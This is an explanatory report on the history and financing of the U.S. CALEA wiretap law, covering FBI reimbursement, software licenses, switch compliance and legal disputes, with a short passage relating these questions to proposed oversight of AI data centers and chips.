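# Who paid for CALEA's wiretap capabilities, how long they took, and what that implies for AI data centers

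## What CALEA required and who had to act

The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) is a United States federal law that requires telephone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps when a court orders them. Congress enacted it on October 25, 1994, after the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had argued that new telephone technology was making lawful surveillance harder. It applies to carriers, meaning companies paid to transmit or switch communications for the public, including mobile operators. CALEA established who had to make the equipment ready, by when, and at whose expense, but gave the police no new authority to wiretap.

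### Why wiretaps became harder

On an old-fashioned telephone line, one subscriber's calls ran over one pair of wires, and an investigator with a court order could tap them by attaching wires to the terminal posts. In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), a federal appeals case about CALEA's scope, Circuit Judge Tatel observed that wiretaps worked well as long as callers used "plain old telephone service". So did two simpler devices that police also used, the pen register, which records the numbers a person dials, and the trap and trace device, which records the numbers of incoming calls.

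This had changed by the early 1990s. With call forwarding, a switch (the equipment that routes calls) could send a call elsewhere before it reached the tapped line. Mobile phones had no line to tap, so calls had to be intercepted inside the carrier's system, which could handle only a limited number of intercepts at once. Digital transmission carried many customers' traffic together, and carriers could not always separate out one person's. After the breakup of the Bell System, the old national telephone monopoly, investigators also had to settle technical problems with many companies instead of one. In its report on the bill, *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the House Judiciary Committee considered the popular label "digital telephony" too narrow for these problems, since call forwarding had long existed on analog networks.

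In 1970, a telephone company that had refused to help the FBI with a wiretap won its case in a federal appeals court. Within two months, Congress required companies to give technical assistance in return for their reasonable expenses. This requirement covered particular taps on existing networks. Before CALEA, no court had decided whether a company also had to design its network so that taps were possible.

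It is less certain how badly the new technology hurt investigations. In March 1994 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, testified that an informal survey of police agencies had found 91 cases in which technical obstacles prevented them from fully carrying out authorized surveillance. Some people still doubted that there was a problem, so the FBI surveyed agencies again and in April gave Congress a list of 183 cases. The largest group, 54 cases, involved cellular systems that had run out of ports for intercepts. In another 33, the carrier could not capture dialed digits at the same time as the audio. Smaller groups involved speed dialing and call waiting (20), voice mail (12) and call forwarding (10). The FBI wanted the law, it supplied the details on condition that they stay confidential, and the tally does not include a matching count of wiretaps that worked.

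Other witnesses supported a more modest version of the claim. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, confirmed that the obstacles were real, but its testimony *Electronic Surveillance* (1994) reported that agencies could still conduct most court-approved wiretaps. Roy Neel, speaking for the telephone industry, conceded that agencies would probably soon lose much of their ability to tap some new services. Congress was therefore responding to a trend, before wiretapping had broken down.

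### The four capabilities

Section 103 of the Act lists what a carrier's network must be able to do, in every case under a court order or other lawful authorization. In the vocabulary of CALEA these functions are the "capability" requirements:

1. The carrier must be able to isolate a target's communications quickly and let the government intercept them, and nobody else's, as they pass through the network.
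2. It must be able to isolate call-identifying information, the dialing or signaling data that show where a call comes from and where it goes, so far as that information is reasonably available to it.
3. It must be able to deliver both in a format that the government can transmit to a place away from the carrier's premises.
4. It must be able to do all this unobtrusively, with little interference to the customer's service, while protecting both the privacy of other people's communications and the secrecy of the intercept.

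CALEA lists the functions carriers must provide, but Congress left the engineering to the industry. No police agency may demand a particular design or forbid a new feature. The House committee added that a carrier need not make every component compliant, so long as each communication can be intercepted at some point in the network. The committee meant the list to set both the minimum and the maximum that carriers could be required to provide, and it urged a narrow reading.

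CALEA exempts private networks and "information services", which in 1994 meant electronic mail, online services and internet access. Carriers do not have to decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. Only an employee of the carrier, not the police, can switch on an intercept inside the carrier's switching premises.

Even with these limits, industry and privacy groups fought the government over the meaning of "call-identifying information" up to the appeals court, where Judge Tatel found that the statute did not clearly limit the phrase to telephone numbers.

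### Capability and capacity

Capability is what a network can do for one intercept. Capacity, the subject of section 104, is how many intercepts it can run at once. A mobile carrier whose switch could isolate any customer's calls but had ports for only five intercepts would have the capability, but might lack the capacity in a large city. The FBI's 54 cases of exhausted cellular ports were failures of capacity, while the cases of missing dialed digits and forwarded calls were failures of capability.

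Congress set separate deadlines and payment rules for capability and capacity. Section 104 (*Notices of capacity requirements* in the U.S. Code) gave the Attorney General one year to publish two estimates. The first was the number of intercepts, pen registers and trap and trace devices that agencies might be using simultaneously by October 1998, and the second was the maximum they might need after that. Carriers then had until three years after the notice or four years after enactment, whichever was later, to meet the first figure and be able to expand to the second. They also had to report within 180 days of the notice which of their systems fell short. Until the Attorney General agreed to reimburse the cost of expansion, the law treated the carrier as meeting the notice.

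According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (March 2009), the FBI did not announce its estimates for local, cellular and similar mobile service until March 1998, more than two years after the Act's deadline. Three years from the announcement would be 2001. The industry protested that the estimates would require carriers to accommodate thousands of simultaneous wiretaps.

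### Who had to act

Congress made the Attorney General responsible for carrying out the Act, and the Attorney General delegated the work to the FBI in February 1995. The FBI then estimated capacity, consulted the industry about technical standards, wrote the reimbursement rules and chose which carriers to pay, in line with law enforcement priorities. The FBI was therefore deciding how many intercepts the networks had to support while also wanting those intercepts for its own cases.

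CALEA left most of the questions on which the FBI and the carriers were likely to disagree to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the telephone industry. The FCC can decide that providers of a new kind of service count as carriers, as it did in August 2005 for broadband access and for internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network. It can set a technical standard itself if the industry fails to write one or if anyone petitions that a standard is deficient. It can extend the deadline after consulting the Attorney General. It also rules on petitions about cost, in which a carrier or any other interested party asks whether compliance is "reasonably achievable" for equipment installed after January 1, 1995. The FCC has a year to answer and weighs eleven factors, which run from national security to residential telephone rates.

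CALEA places the legal duty on carriers, but few could meet it alone because the changes had to be made largely in switches that other companies designed. Section 106 therefore requires switch manufacturers to supply the necessary features "on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge", but it sets no specific deadline or price. The House committee expected carriers and manufacturers to agree on a price by ordinary contract and saw no need for the government to regulate it.

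The industry's standards bodies also had a good deal of influence. A carrier that follows a published industry standard has a safe harbor, so the law counts it as compliant. The underlying duty applies even if no standard exists.

A federal court may order a carrier or manufacturer to comply with the Act and may fine it up to $10,000 a day. The court must first find that the police have no reasonable alternative and that compliance is reasonably achievable, or would have been if the company had acted in time.

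Congress originally assigned GAO to audit the payments. An October 1996 amendment, noted in the U.S. Code's *Reports* section, moved the recurring audits to the Justice Department's Inspector General, who now reports to Congress every two years on what equipment complies with the Act and whether the payments were reasonable. Much of what the public knows about CALEA's costs comes from these audits, including the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006).

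### The bargain of 1994

Under CALEA, who paid depended on the age of the equipment. The Attorney General could agree to pay all reasonable costs directly associated with modifying equipment that a carrier had installed or deployed on or before January 1, 1995, usually called grandfathered equipment. Carriers paid to make newer equipment comply, unless the FCC found that compliance was not reasonably achievable, in which case the Attorney General could cover the additional cost.

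Both kinds of payment depended on Congress appropriating the money. If a carrier asked for payment on an old switch and the Attorney General did not agree to pay, the Act deemed the switch compliant until the carrier replaced it, significantly upgraded it or otherwise made a major modification. The same applied to newer equipment if the FCC had excused it and the Attorney General declined to pay. In either case, the carrier stayed within the law even though the police still could not run the intercept.

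The House committee supported using public money because reimbursement would ease the burden on the industry and give Congress oversight of the program. Congress would have to vote the funds and would receive yearly accounts of how the Attorney General had spent them. The Act authorized a total of $500 million for fiscal years 1995 to 1998, but no firm estimate supported that figure. In August 1994, GAO had told Congress that it could not estimate the total cost and that the FBI had not yet precisely defined its capacity needs. The committee's draft would have authorized whatever further sums were necessary after 1997, but the enacted text did not.

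The draft had also used the date of enactment as the cutoff between old and new equipment. The final Act moved the cutoff to January 1, 1995, about ten weeks after enactment.

On time, carriers had four years to meet the capability requirements, and the FCC could extend that by up to two years at a time if the technology was not available. Three dates govern nearly everything that followed:

- October 25, 1994: Congress enacts CALEA, and the four years begin.
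- January 1, 1995: the cut-off between equipment the government would have to pay to modify and equipment that carriers would modify at their own cost.
- October 25, 1998: the original deadline for the four capabilities.

The second and third dates are nearly four years apart. A carrier that installed a switch in 1996 did not yet have to make it tappable, but it would normally have to do so at its own expense by October 1998, to a standard that was still unfinished when it bought the switch.

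### The same questions for AI computing

Proposals to oversee artificial intelligence through its hardware raise the same questions of cost and time for another industry. A compute provider is a company that owns or operates data centers and rents out computing power, including for AI. An accelerator is a chip specialized for AI computation, such as a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit). CALEA itself is a poor fit for compute providers because Congress exempted information services, which include storing and processing information for customers over a network.

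An oversight capability here is a function built into chips, data centers or cloud services that lets an authorized body check how they are used. Customer identification means that a provider verifies who is renting large amounts of computing power. Usage records show how much computing power each customer uses, and when. A chip location check gives evidence of where an accelerator is. On-chip licensing lets an accelerator work, or work at full speed, only while it holds a valid authorization.

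## What the $500 million could pay for and what it bought

CALEA authorized $500 million in later spending. Before a carrier received any of it, Congress had to pass a budget law that supplied the money, and the FBI, acting for the Attorney General, had to sign an agreement with the carrier.

### Authorization, appropriation and agreement

Congress's own budget committees learn from an authorization how much a program may cost. CALEA's authorization, in section 1009 of the U.S. Code, set a total of $500 million for fiscal years 1995 to 1998 without dividing it by year. (A federal fiscal year runs from October to September.) An appropriation is a separate law that lets an agency draw money from the Treasury. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit more than Congress has appropriated, so the FBI could not promise carriers any of the $500 million based on the authorization alone.

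Carriers had no right to payment even after Congress appropriated money. CALEA provides that the Attorney General "may agree" to pay, "subject to the availability of appropriations". The FBI's *Implementation of Section 109 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1997), which added part 100 to title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, set the procedure for reaching an agreement and required carriers to have one before spending. A carrier that modified its old switches in 1998 without an agreement and then billed the FBI could not recover the cost. The FBI also confirmed that carriers did not have to spend anything on reimbursable work until they had an agreement, which gave them a good reason to wait.

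### Where the figure came from

Before Congress passed CALEA, the industry expected compliance to cost $3 billion to $5 billion and the FBI's director expected $500 million to $1 billion, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004). Congress authorized $500 million, the lowest figure in the FBI's range and between a tenth and a sixth of the industry's estimate.

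The Inspector General's auditors took their explanation of the $500 million figure from a 1995 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. The study described the figure as a compromise between estimates that, on both sides, generally lacked formal engineering analysis. Better estimates would have been hard to produce in 1994, because the FBI had not yet defined its capacity needs and there was no technical standard. The industry did not publish even an interim standard until December 1997.

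Later estimates were still uncertain. In 1998 and 1999 the industry's figure fell to $1.3 billion. In December 2003 the FBI put its remaining needs at about $254 million, $204 million more than it had left. Those needs included new work, such as locating mobile phones and following calls made through toll-free numbers and calling cards, so the figure does not show how far the original estimate fell short. The FBI had no estimate for the cost of capacity. The auditors agreed that the remaining money was unlikely to be enough, but they doubted that anyone could determine CALEA's cost with much precision.

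### When the money arrived

On September 30, 1996, almost two years after it passed CALEA, Congress created the Telecommunications Carrier Compliance Fund, from which the FBI paid for CALEA work. The FBI had to send an implementation plan to the members of the judiciary and appropriations committees before it could spend anything. It sent the plan in March 1997 and projected payments of $100 million a year for five years.

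The deposits followed a different pattern, as the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported in its 2006 audit:

| Fiscal year | Deposits | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $102,580,270 | $60 million appropriation, $40 million from the Justice Department's working capital fund, and about $2.6 million from the Customs and Postal Inspection Services |
| 1998 | None | |
| 1999 | None | |
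| 2000 | $196,000,000 | Regular appropriation of $15 million and a supplemental one of $181 million |
| 2001 | $200,976,876 | Regular appropriation |
| Total | $499,557,146 | |

The fund had received about a fifth of its money by the original deadline of October 25, 1998. The other 79 percent, almost $397 million, came in fiscal 2000 and 2001, after the years the authorization covered.

A shortage of money does not explain why carriers missed the 1998 deadline. The FBI had more than $100 million by then and had paid none of it out. In January 1998 it told Congress that only one manufacturer expected to have suitable software in time, while the industry and the FBI were still disputing the technical standard. Money became a constraint in September 1999, when the FBI's first large agreement committed $101.8 million, nearly everything in the fund. The FBI could not make another commitment of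 that size until Congress appropriated more.

### Which costs were eligible

Part 100 reimbursed only "plant costs", the costs of physically modifying switches and other network equipment, and only when the carrier incurred them because of CALEA. Eligible items included installation, inspection, testing, and direct supervision and office support for the work. CALEA also allowed carriers to recover the direct costs of developing the modifications and training staff to use them. The regulation covered grandfathered equipment, capacity, and newer equipment that the FCC had excused.

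The FBI would not pay for general administration (legal work, accounting, procurement and human resources), marketing or customer service. It also would not pay for depreciation, routine network operations, connecting and serving the carrier's own customers, or any extra cost of the carrier finishing late. The agency requesting a wiretap would continue to pay for the telephone lines that carried the intercepted calls to the police.

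Under these rules, at a small mobile company where the chief executive was also the network engineer, the FBI would pay for the hours the executive spent fitting the CALEA software into the network, but not for the hours spent running the business. If a modification also had a commercial use, the carrier could recover only the incremental cost of making it suitable for law enforcement. The FBI did not say how to calculate this cost and left it to negotiations with each carrier.

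The carrier had to prove that each cost was reasonable. It had to submit line-by-line estimates with supporting data and justify the prices of suppliers that had no competitors. The FBI considered using the ordinary federal procurement rules but rejected them, partly because they let a contractor recover indirect costs and make a profit, while CALEA restricts payment to direct costs. A carrier that accepted the FBI's money could therefore expect, at best, to break even on the direct work and pay its own overhead, so it had little commercial reason to hurry.

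### Why the FBI bought licenses from manufacturers

Under Part 100, the FBI was expected to deal with carriers one at a time. It would choose a carrier, ask for a proposal, negotiate the cost and sign an agreement. The carrier would then do the work and claim payment. The FBI used this procedure for very little of the money.

Most of the change that CALEA required in a modern switch was to its software, which the switch's manufacturer had to write. If the FBI had reimbursed each carrier, every carrier would have bought the software from its own manufacturer and billed the FBI for it, with little incentive to bargain. The FBI's general counsel made this argument for central buying in February 1999, saying it reduced the manufacturers' opportunity to earn "substantial profit" from carriers that would then bill the government.

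The FBI instead bought right-to-use licenses. Under each license, the manufacturer provided its CALEA software free to the carriers that used its equipment. The FBI expected a volume discount from buying for the whole country at once. It also had far fewer companies to negotiate with. Five manufacturers accounted for more than 90 percent of U.S. telephone equipment lines, while about 1,400 carriers asked for extensions in 2000 alone.

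CALEA at that time permitted reimbursement only of carriers' costs, so the FBI included a carrier in each agreement. It began negotiating in February 1998. In the first agreement, on September 10, 1999, the FBI agreed to reimburse Ameritech, a regional telephone company, for buying the software from Nortel, a Canadian manufacturer. Nortel received the payments, and its license covered every carrier in the country that used the specified equipment. The FBI made similar agreements with Lucent and Bell Atlantic in March 2000, for $170 million, and with other pairs of companies through 2001.

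In 2002 and 2003 the FBI spent another $50 million on "dial-out" software. The earlier software sent intercepted calls to the police over dedicated lines, which agencies had to order weeks or months ahead and which were expensive. Dial-out software sent the calls over the ordinary telephone network. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported these approximate amounts in 2004, in millions of dollars:

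| Manufacturer | Original licenses | Dial-out licenses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent | 170 | 19.6 | 189 |
| Nortel | 102 | 10.7 | 113 |
| Siemens | 40 | 19.8 | 60 |
| Motorola | 55 | None | 55 |
| AG Communications | 30 | None | 30 |
| Total | 397 | 50.1 | 447 |

According to the FBI, the manufacturers had first asked for $734 million, so the final price was about 39 percent lower. The FBI did bargain, but an opening offer is a poor measure of what something costs. The manufacturers repeatedly refused to provide adequate cost or pricing data, so the FBI could not do the usual analysis of whether the price was fair. In June 1999 it wrote a formal justification for going ahead without the data. The auditors declined to give an opinion on whether the license prices were reasonable, both in 2000 and in every later audit of those prices. The regulation made carriers document each line of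 their costs, but most of the money went to manufacturers that documented almost nothing.

The 2006 audit also noted that carriers could install the licensed software on switches from before or after the January 1, 1995 cutoff. The FBI's purchase therefore spared carriers a software cost that the Act had left them to pay on newer equipment.

### From a license to a working wiretap

In a September 2000 opinion, the FBI's lawyers wrote that the license agreements did not guarantee that carriers would have working solutions, and that Congress would have to provide more money to deploy them fully. The licenses ensured only that carriers could have the software for free.

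After the government paid for the software license, the carrier still had to load the software onto each switch and activate it. It also had to work out engineering and provisioning practices, write security policies and, in some cases, install additional hardware. Its staff had to learn how to run an intercept, and the police needed a way to receive the results and a room equipped to record them. A failure at any of these points could leave investigators without a wiretap.

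Many carriers had not even finished loading the software. By the time of the 2004 audit, CALEA software was loaded on 4,619 of 11,742 pre-1995 wireline (fixed-line telephone) switches (39 percent) and 1,508 of 2,935 newer ones (51 percent). Coverage was better in the places where police had done the most wiretapping in the past, which the FBI treated as priority locations. The software was on 54 percent of the older wireline switches there and 62 percent of the newer ones. For wireless switches, the figure was 85 percent for both age groups.

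### The price of activation

The activation agreements were supposed to close this gap. In the FBI's first discussions with carriers, GTE submitted a proposal in 1999, SBC in 2000 and Verizon in 2001 and 2002. Their estimates together exceeded the entire $500 million, and the FBI called them exorbitant. GTE wrote its proposal before the licenses existed, but SBC and Verizon had already taken the free software into account.

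The one early exception was for the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The FBI agreed to pay the carrier Qwest $6.2 million to prepare its network there. Of that, $2.2 million came from CALEA money and the rest from a counterterrorism fund. The work involved 29 designated switches, or roughly $214,000 each, although Qwest and the FBI also had to plan a network for delivering the intercepts.

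In mid-2003 the FBI opened talks with four large carriers about activating the software on their pre-1995 switches. It estimated that agreements with all four would make about 90 percent of the country's wireline switches compliant. By September 2005 it had settled with two of them, which the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) identified as Verizon and BellSouth:

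- Verizon accepted $2.9 million for 1,158 switches, an average that the FBI put at $2,530 each.
- BellSouth accepted $1.6 million for 667 switches, or $2,410 each.

Both prices included the dial-out software features. They were low partly because the FBI refused to cover some costs. Its finance division reviewed Verizon's proposal in October 2004 and recommended that the FBI pay for training, security changes, software testing and the direct cost of activation on three major types of switch, but not for Verizon's other operating and support costs.

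Talks with a third carrier slowed because of staff turnover there. The fourth had initially proposed $170 million, several times what remained in the fund, and the FBI described the proposal as completely unjustified. At Verizon's price, $170 million would have paid for about 67,000 switches, more than four times the number of wireline switches the FBI had counted nationwide. The carrier may have wanted payment for costs the FBI considered ineligible, or its equipment may have needed much more work than Verizon's.

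The same arithmetic suggests that activation did not have to be expensive. Activating all 11,742 older wireline switches in the 2004 audit at about $2,500 each would have cost about $29 million, when the fund still held about $45 million. This is probably a low estimate, since smaller carriers had fewer switches over which to spread the fixed costs of training and security, and some types of switch might have needed new hardware. But $29 million is a small fraction of the $447 million that the FBI had already committed to licenses.

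### How many switches could run a wiretap

The FBI's best-known estimates of CALEA compliance are that carriers had activated the software on:

- 10 to 20 percent of wireline switches
- about 50 percent of pre-1995 wireless switches
- about 90 percent of post-1995 wireless switches

These figures are estimates by FBI officials, and they appear in the 2004 audit and unchanged in the 2006 audit. The 2004 audit is inconsistent about what they are percentages of. Its summary applies them to all equipment, but a passage in its body applies them only to switches that already had the software loaded. If the passage in the body is right, carriers had activated the software on only about 4 to 8 percent of all wireline switches. That reading also fits the wireless figures better, because carriers could hardly have activated the software on 90 percent of newer wireless switches if they had loaded it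 on only 85 percent.

In 2006 the FBI explained how it arrived at its estimates. Since 2000 it had offered flexible deployment programs, in which it supported a carrier's request for more time if the carrier supplied its installation schedule. About 1,400 carriers filed for extensions in the first round and about 400 in 2004, so the FBI concluded that the other 1,000 had finished the work. It also counted as compliant the 15 to 20 percent of wireline switches that had never been part of the programs, because nobody had asked for more time to modify them.

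The auditors could not vouch for this method. States license telephone carriers, and the FCC told the auditors that it did not know how many carriers there were. The 400 carriers in the last round were not necessarily among the original 1,400, so subtracting 400 from 1,400 might mean little. No rule required carriers to report which of their switches complied. A carrier that filed nothing might have finished the work, or it might have been taking the chance that the police would never ask it for a wiretap.

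Other evidence points to a higher figure. Five wireline carriers told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General for its 2006 audit that 2,909 of their 5,420 switches (54 percent) were compliant. Those 2,909 alone would be about 20 percent of all wireline switches in the 2004 count, which is the top of the FBI's range. The five carriers were not a random sample, and the auditors did not check their answers. Most of the switches that still lacked the capability were old ones for which the carriers were awaiting payment.

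In December 2005 the FBI surveyed carriers. The 258 that responded reported on 3,858 switches and had installed and activated the software on 3,538 of them, or 92 percent. But 1,530 switches, nearly 40 percent, still could not produce a compliant wiretap. In 169 cases the carrier had not installed the software, and in another 151 it had not activated it. The remaining 1,210 had active software, but the carrier had not trained its staff to use it or had not otherwise made it available to the police. CALEA had made training a reimbursable cost from the start. Participation in the survey was voluntary, and carriers that had done the work were probably more willing to answer, so the share of unusable switches may have been higher among those that did not respond.

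Where everything was in place, wiretaps became much easier to run, mostly on wireless networks. One carrier official said that before CALEA, carrier staff and police both had to be at the switch during the surveillance, and intercept data could take several weeks to arrive. Afterward, the carrier could set up any intercept in its network from one central location. A New York law enforcement official said his agency could start a wiretap on a mobile phone within a day.

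### What became of the last $45 million

In 2006 about $45 million remained. The FBI wanted to finish its negotiations with the large wireline carriers and spend the rest on smaller ones, such as Cincinnati Bell and Alltel. The auditors asked it to reconsider. By then, 88 percent of court-authorized wiretaps were for portable devices. Four wireline carriers in areas with heavy wiretapping reported that CALEA features were required for only a small share of their intercept orders from 2002 to 2004, ranging from less than 1 percent to 6.25 percent. Low demand was only part of the reason, since police also said that high carrier fees and noncompliance discouraged them from asking. But the FBI could not show how many investigations had suffered, and none of the 57 case examples it gave the auditors described a problem with a wireline intercept.

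The FBI paid Verizon and BellSouth their $4.5 million in 2006 and early 2007. It did not test the switches itself and relied on the carriers' certificates that the software was active. The auditors again could not say whether the price was reasonable, because the FBI had no independent cost data or competing bids to compare it with. The FBI had accepted BellSouth's price partly because it was in line with Verizon's. The auditors also could not judge whether the work was cost-effective, because neither carrier tracked how many intercepts each switch had handled.

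In 2007 Congress took back $40.3 million of the fund, and the FBI gave up its plans for agreements with more wireline carriers. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General gave the final account in its 2008 audit. Of the $499.5 million, the FBI had spent $451.7 million on licenses and $7.5 million on deployment, activation and testing by carriers, a ratio of about 60 to 1. The fund held $5,037 at the end of 2007. In addition, by 2006 the FBI had spent about $93 million of its own on administering the program, mostly for outside technical experts, and more than $40 million on improvised methods of tapping switches for which carriers had no CALEA solution.

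## Equipment installed before 1995

The FBI's activation talks concerned switches installed before January 1, 1995, because CALEA grandfathered them. Carriers and the FBI disagreed about which equipment qualified and what a carrier could do to an old switch without ending its grandfathered status.

### What the law protected

Section 109(a) of CALEA lets the Attorney General agree to pay carriers for modifying equipment, facilities and services "installed or deployed" on or before January 1, 1995. If a carrier has requested payment under the FBI's procedures and the Attorney General has not agreed to pay, section 109(d) treats the equipment as compliant until the carrier replaces it, significantly upgrades it or otherwise makes a major modification to it.

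A carrier had to request payment before it could claim deemed-compliant status under section 109(d). Even if it never did, section 108(c)(3), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Enforcement orders*, bars a court from ordering it to modify equipment from before the cutoff unless the Attorney General has agreed to pay or the carrier has since replaced or significantly upgraded the equipment. A carrier that did not request payment therefore took little risk.

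The government also had to agree to pay all the reasonable costs. If the FBI offered to pay a carrier for installing software on an old switch but not for training staff to use it, the switch would still be deemed compliant under the wording of section 109(d), because training is a recoverable cost under CALEA. Carriers seem to have applied similar reasoning to the FBI's nationwide software licenses. In 2006, several could have had the software for free but were still waiting for the FBI to pay for activation.

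A significant upgrade ended the carrier's protection and, under the FBI's rules, its chance of payment. The FBI's 1997 cost regulation limited reimbursement using the words "until the equipment, facility, or service is replaced," which it took from section 109(d) and which do not appear in section 109(a). In its 1998 proposal on upgrades, the FBI acknowledged that section 109(d) specifically concerned compliance, but maintained that the phrase also bore directly on payment. The carrier then had to make an upgraded switch compliant by the general deadline and at its own expense, as if it had been installed after 1995, unless the FCC gave the carrier more time or excused it because of the cost.

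### The dispute over "installed or deployed"

Congress did not define "installed or deployed", but the FBI's regulation did. Equipment qualified if, on a specific switching system, it was "operable and available for use by the carrier's customers" on the cutoff date. This test applied to each switch separately, whereas the trade associations wanted one that applied to types of equipment. They argued that "deployed" meant commercially available, so a carrier could have the government pay to modify a switch installed later if the manufacturer was already selling that model before 1995.

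On April 27, 1998, two wireless industry groups, the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association and the Personal Communications Industry Association, sued the Attorney General, the Justice Department, the FBI and its director in federal court in Washington. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* asked the court to declare the FBI's definition unlawful and stop the FBI from enforcing it. The associations argued that the FBI had given the same meaning to two different words in the Act, "installed" and "deployed", and that Congress meant the government to pay for modifying all the equipment that existed when it passed the Act.

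Their practical argument rested on several examples:

- A carrier installs a switch on January 1, 1995 and an identical one on January 2. The government may pay to modify the first, but the carrier must pay for the second.
- A carrier has the second switch in storage on the cutoff date, or has a contract to buy it. The stored switch does not qualify, and the carrier must cancel or renegotiate the contract to get a switch with CALEA capabilities at its own cost.
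- A new company enters a market on January 2, 1995 with the same type of switch as its established competitor. The new company has to fund the development of a CALEA solution, while the competitor pays nothing and the government avoids the expense.

The associations also described a dispute over GSM, a mobile telephone technology that European companies had put into commercial service by mid-1991. By the beginning of 1994 it had 1.3 million subscribers worldwide, and at least one American carrier had installed it before January 1995. The FBI had nevertheless told the industry that it would not reimburse carriers using GSM. Most American companies that used it were new entrants, because the FCC had only just begun to auction the radio frequencies they needed.

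The FBI published its reply the next day, in a proposal about upgrades that it had already been preparing. It cited section 109(e)(3), which requires a carrier to submit a claim once it "has installed or deployed" a CALEA modification. The FBI argued that Congress could hardly have meant carriers to claim payment for a modification that was merely on the market or in a warehouse, so "deployed" had to mean in use. It added that Congress had repeatedly tied payment to the date of installation or deployment and had never mentioned commercial availability in connection with old equipment.

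The FBI had the better argument on the text. When the FCC decides whether compliance is reasonably achievable for equipment installed after the cutoff, section 109(b) requires it to consider the extent to which that equipment's design and development began before January 1, 1995. Congress would have had less need for this factor if every pre-1995 design were already grandfathered. The associations were right that the FBI's definition made one of the two words redundant, but statutes often pair words with overlapping meanings.

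The example of the identical switches is weaker than it looks, because any cutoff date treats some similar cases differently. The associations' definition would have done the same to two similar models that reached the market a few days apart. It would also have let the government's obligations grow for years, since carriers could have kept buying 1994 models and asking for payment. The complaint about new entrants was more serious, because companies offering personal communications services, a newer form of mobile service, had no networks to grandfather in January 1995 but competed with cellular companies that did.

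The industry also took this complaint to Congress. Gregson (1998), in *Industry Urges FBI to Change CALEA Definitions*, reported that the House had voted on June 22 to move the cutoff to October 1, 2000, but that the Senate was not expected to take up the bill. The change did not become law, and the cutoff in the U.S. Code is still January 1, 1995.

The federal district court in Washington upheld the FBI's definition on August 28, 2000, in *USTA v. FBI*, according to the FBI's notice in the Federal Register (2001). The United States Telecom Association (USTA), which represented about 1,400 telephone companies, had brought that case. The wireless associations' separate suit was still pending in July 1998. The FBI did not report a separate ruling on it, and it is unclear how that suit ended. USTA appealed, but its appeal, the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Bureau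 of Investigation* (2002), concerned only capacity, so the appeals court did not review the definition.

By the time the district court ruled, less money depended on the definition, because the FBI's first national licenses already covered switches from before and after the cutoff. The definition still determined who paid for activation, training and any new hardware.

### When an old switch became a new one

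Carriers needed to know which changes would end an old switch's protection. Sixteen industry representatives commented on the FBI's draft cost regulation in 1996, and half asked for a definition of "significant upgrade." The FBI asked for suggestions that November and proposed a definition in April 1998.

The FBI first considered a test based on cost, under which spending 20 percent or more of a switch's value on changes to it would count as a significant upgrade. It borrowed the 20 percent threshold by analogy from an accounting rule about when an investor has significant influence over a company and from a limit on foreign ownership of radio licensees. The FBI rejected this test because an expensive change might not affect wiretaps at all. It was also unclear whether the 20 percent should apply to a switch, a feature or the whole network. Technical tests failed too, because each one left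 doubts about some type of equipment.

The FBI settled on what it called a public safety approach, in which the important question was whether a change impeded wiretaps. The FBI proposal of 1998 had two parts:

- For changes that a carrier completed after January 1, 1995 and by October 25, 1998, an upgrade was significant if it fundamentally or substantially changed the network's architecture, or fundamentally altered the type of equipment, and also impeded lawful surveillance.
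- For changes after October 25, 1998, any change that impeded lawful surveillance was significant, however small it was.

Changes that a federal or state statute required did not count. The test for the earlier period was more lenient because carriers had neither a definition nor CALEA technology when they made those changes. The FBI declined to define "replaced", which it thought had a clear and common meaning.

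Carriers objected that compliant technology might still not exist after October 25, 1998. If it did not, a carrier that improved an old switch in 1999 would lose its protection without having any means of complying. The FBI found this persuasive and dropped the October 1998 date. In October 2001 it proposed a new definition, under which a carrier significantly upgraded an old switch only if it activated, added or improved a capability, feature or service and three conditions held:

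1. The change hampered the carrier's ability to deliver intercepted communications or call-identifying information to the police, and the carrier did not correct the problem at its own expense within a reasonable time.
2. The carrier made the change after compliant technology was reasonably available, or should have been.
3. No federal or state statute, rule, regulation or administrative order required the change.

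For the second condition, the FBI generally intended to use December 31, 1999, because the FCC had found in September 1998 that manufacturers should have equipment generally available by then. A carrier could argue for a later date but would need a very compelling case.

The first condition set a low threshold for interference. Some commenters wanted to count only changes that blocked surveillance, but the FBI answered that garbled or intermittent delivery could damage an investigation just as badly. Carriers had also asked the FBI to count only changes that they knew would impede wiretaps. The FBI thought a test of what a carrier knew would be unworkable, so it instead gave carriers time to fix a problem once they learned of it, which offset some of the strictness. In its examples, the FBI treated 24 hours as reasonable when an agency reports the problem while trying to start a wiretap,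 and 72 hours when the carrier finds the problem itself, but it did not intend either as a fixed limit.

In the same proposal, the FBI did define "replaced." A carrier replaced an old switch if it substituted other equipment after compliant technology was, or should have been, reasonably available, whether or not the change harmed wiretaps.

The FBI also changed its position on the move from analog to digital switching. In 1998 it had described the move as an upgrade about whose significance "no argument can be made". By 2001 it had found that carriers removed their analog switches and installed digital ones instead of converting them, which made the change a replacement rather than an upgrade.

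Some carriers argued that a broad definition would take their property for public use without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. The FBI replied that a carrier could keep using its equipment and decide for itself whether to upgrade. It added that carriers had helped with wiretaps for years and could not reasonably have expected to stop. Others argued that the rule would discourage new technology, which CALEA bars the police from prohibiting. The FBI answered, correctly, that it was prohibiting nothing. But the rule made some changes more expensive, and the FBI acknowledged that it wanted carriers to consider CALEA when they made business decisions.

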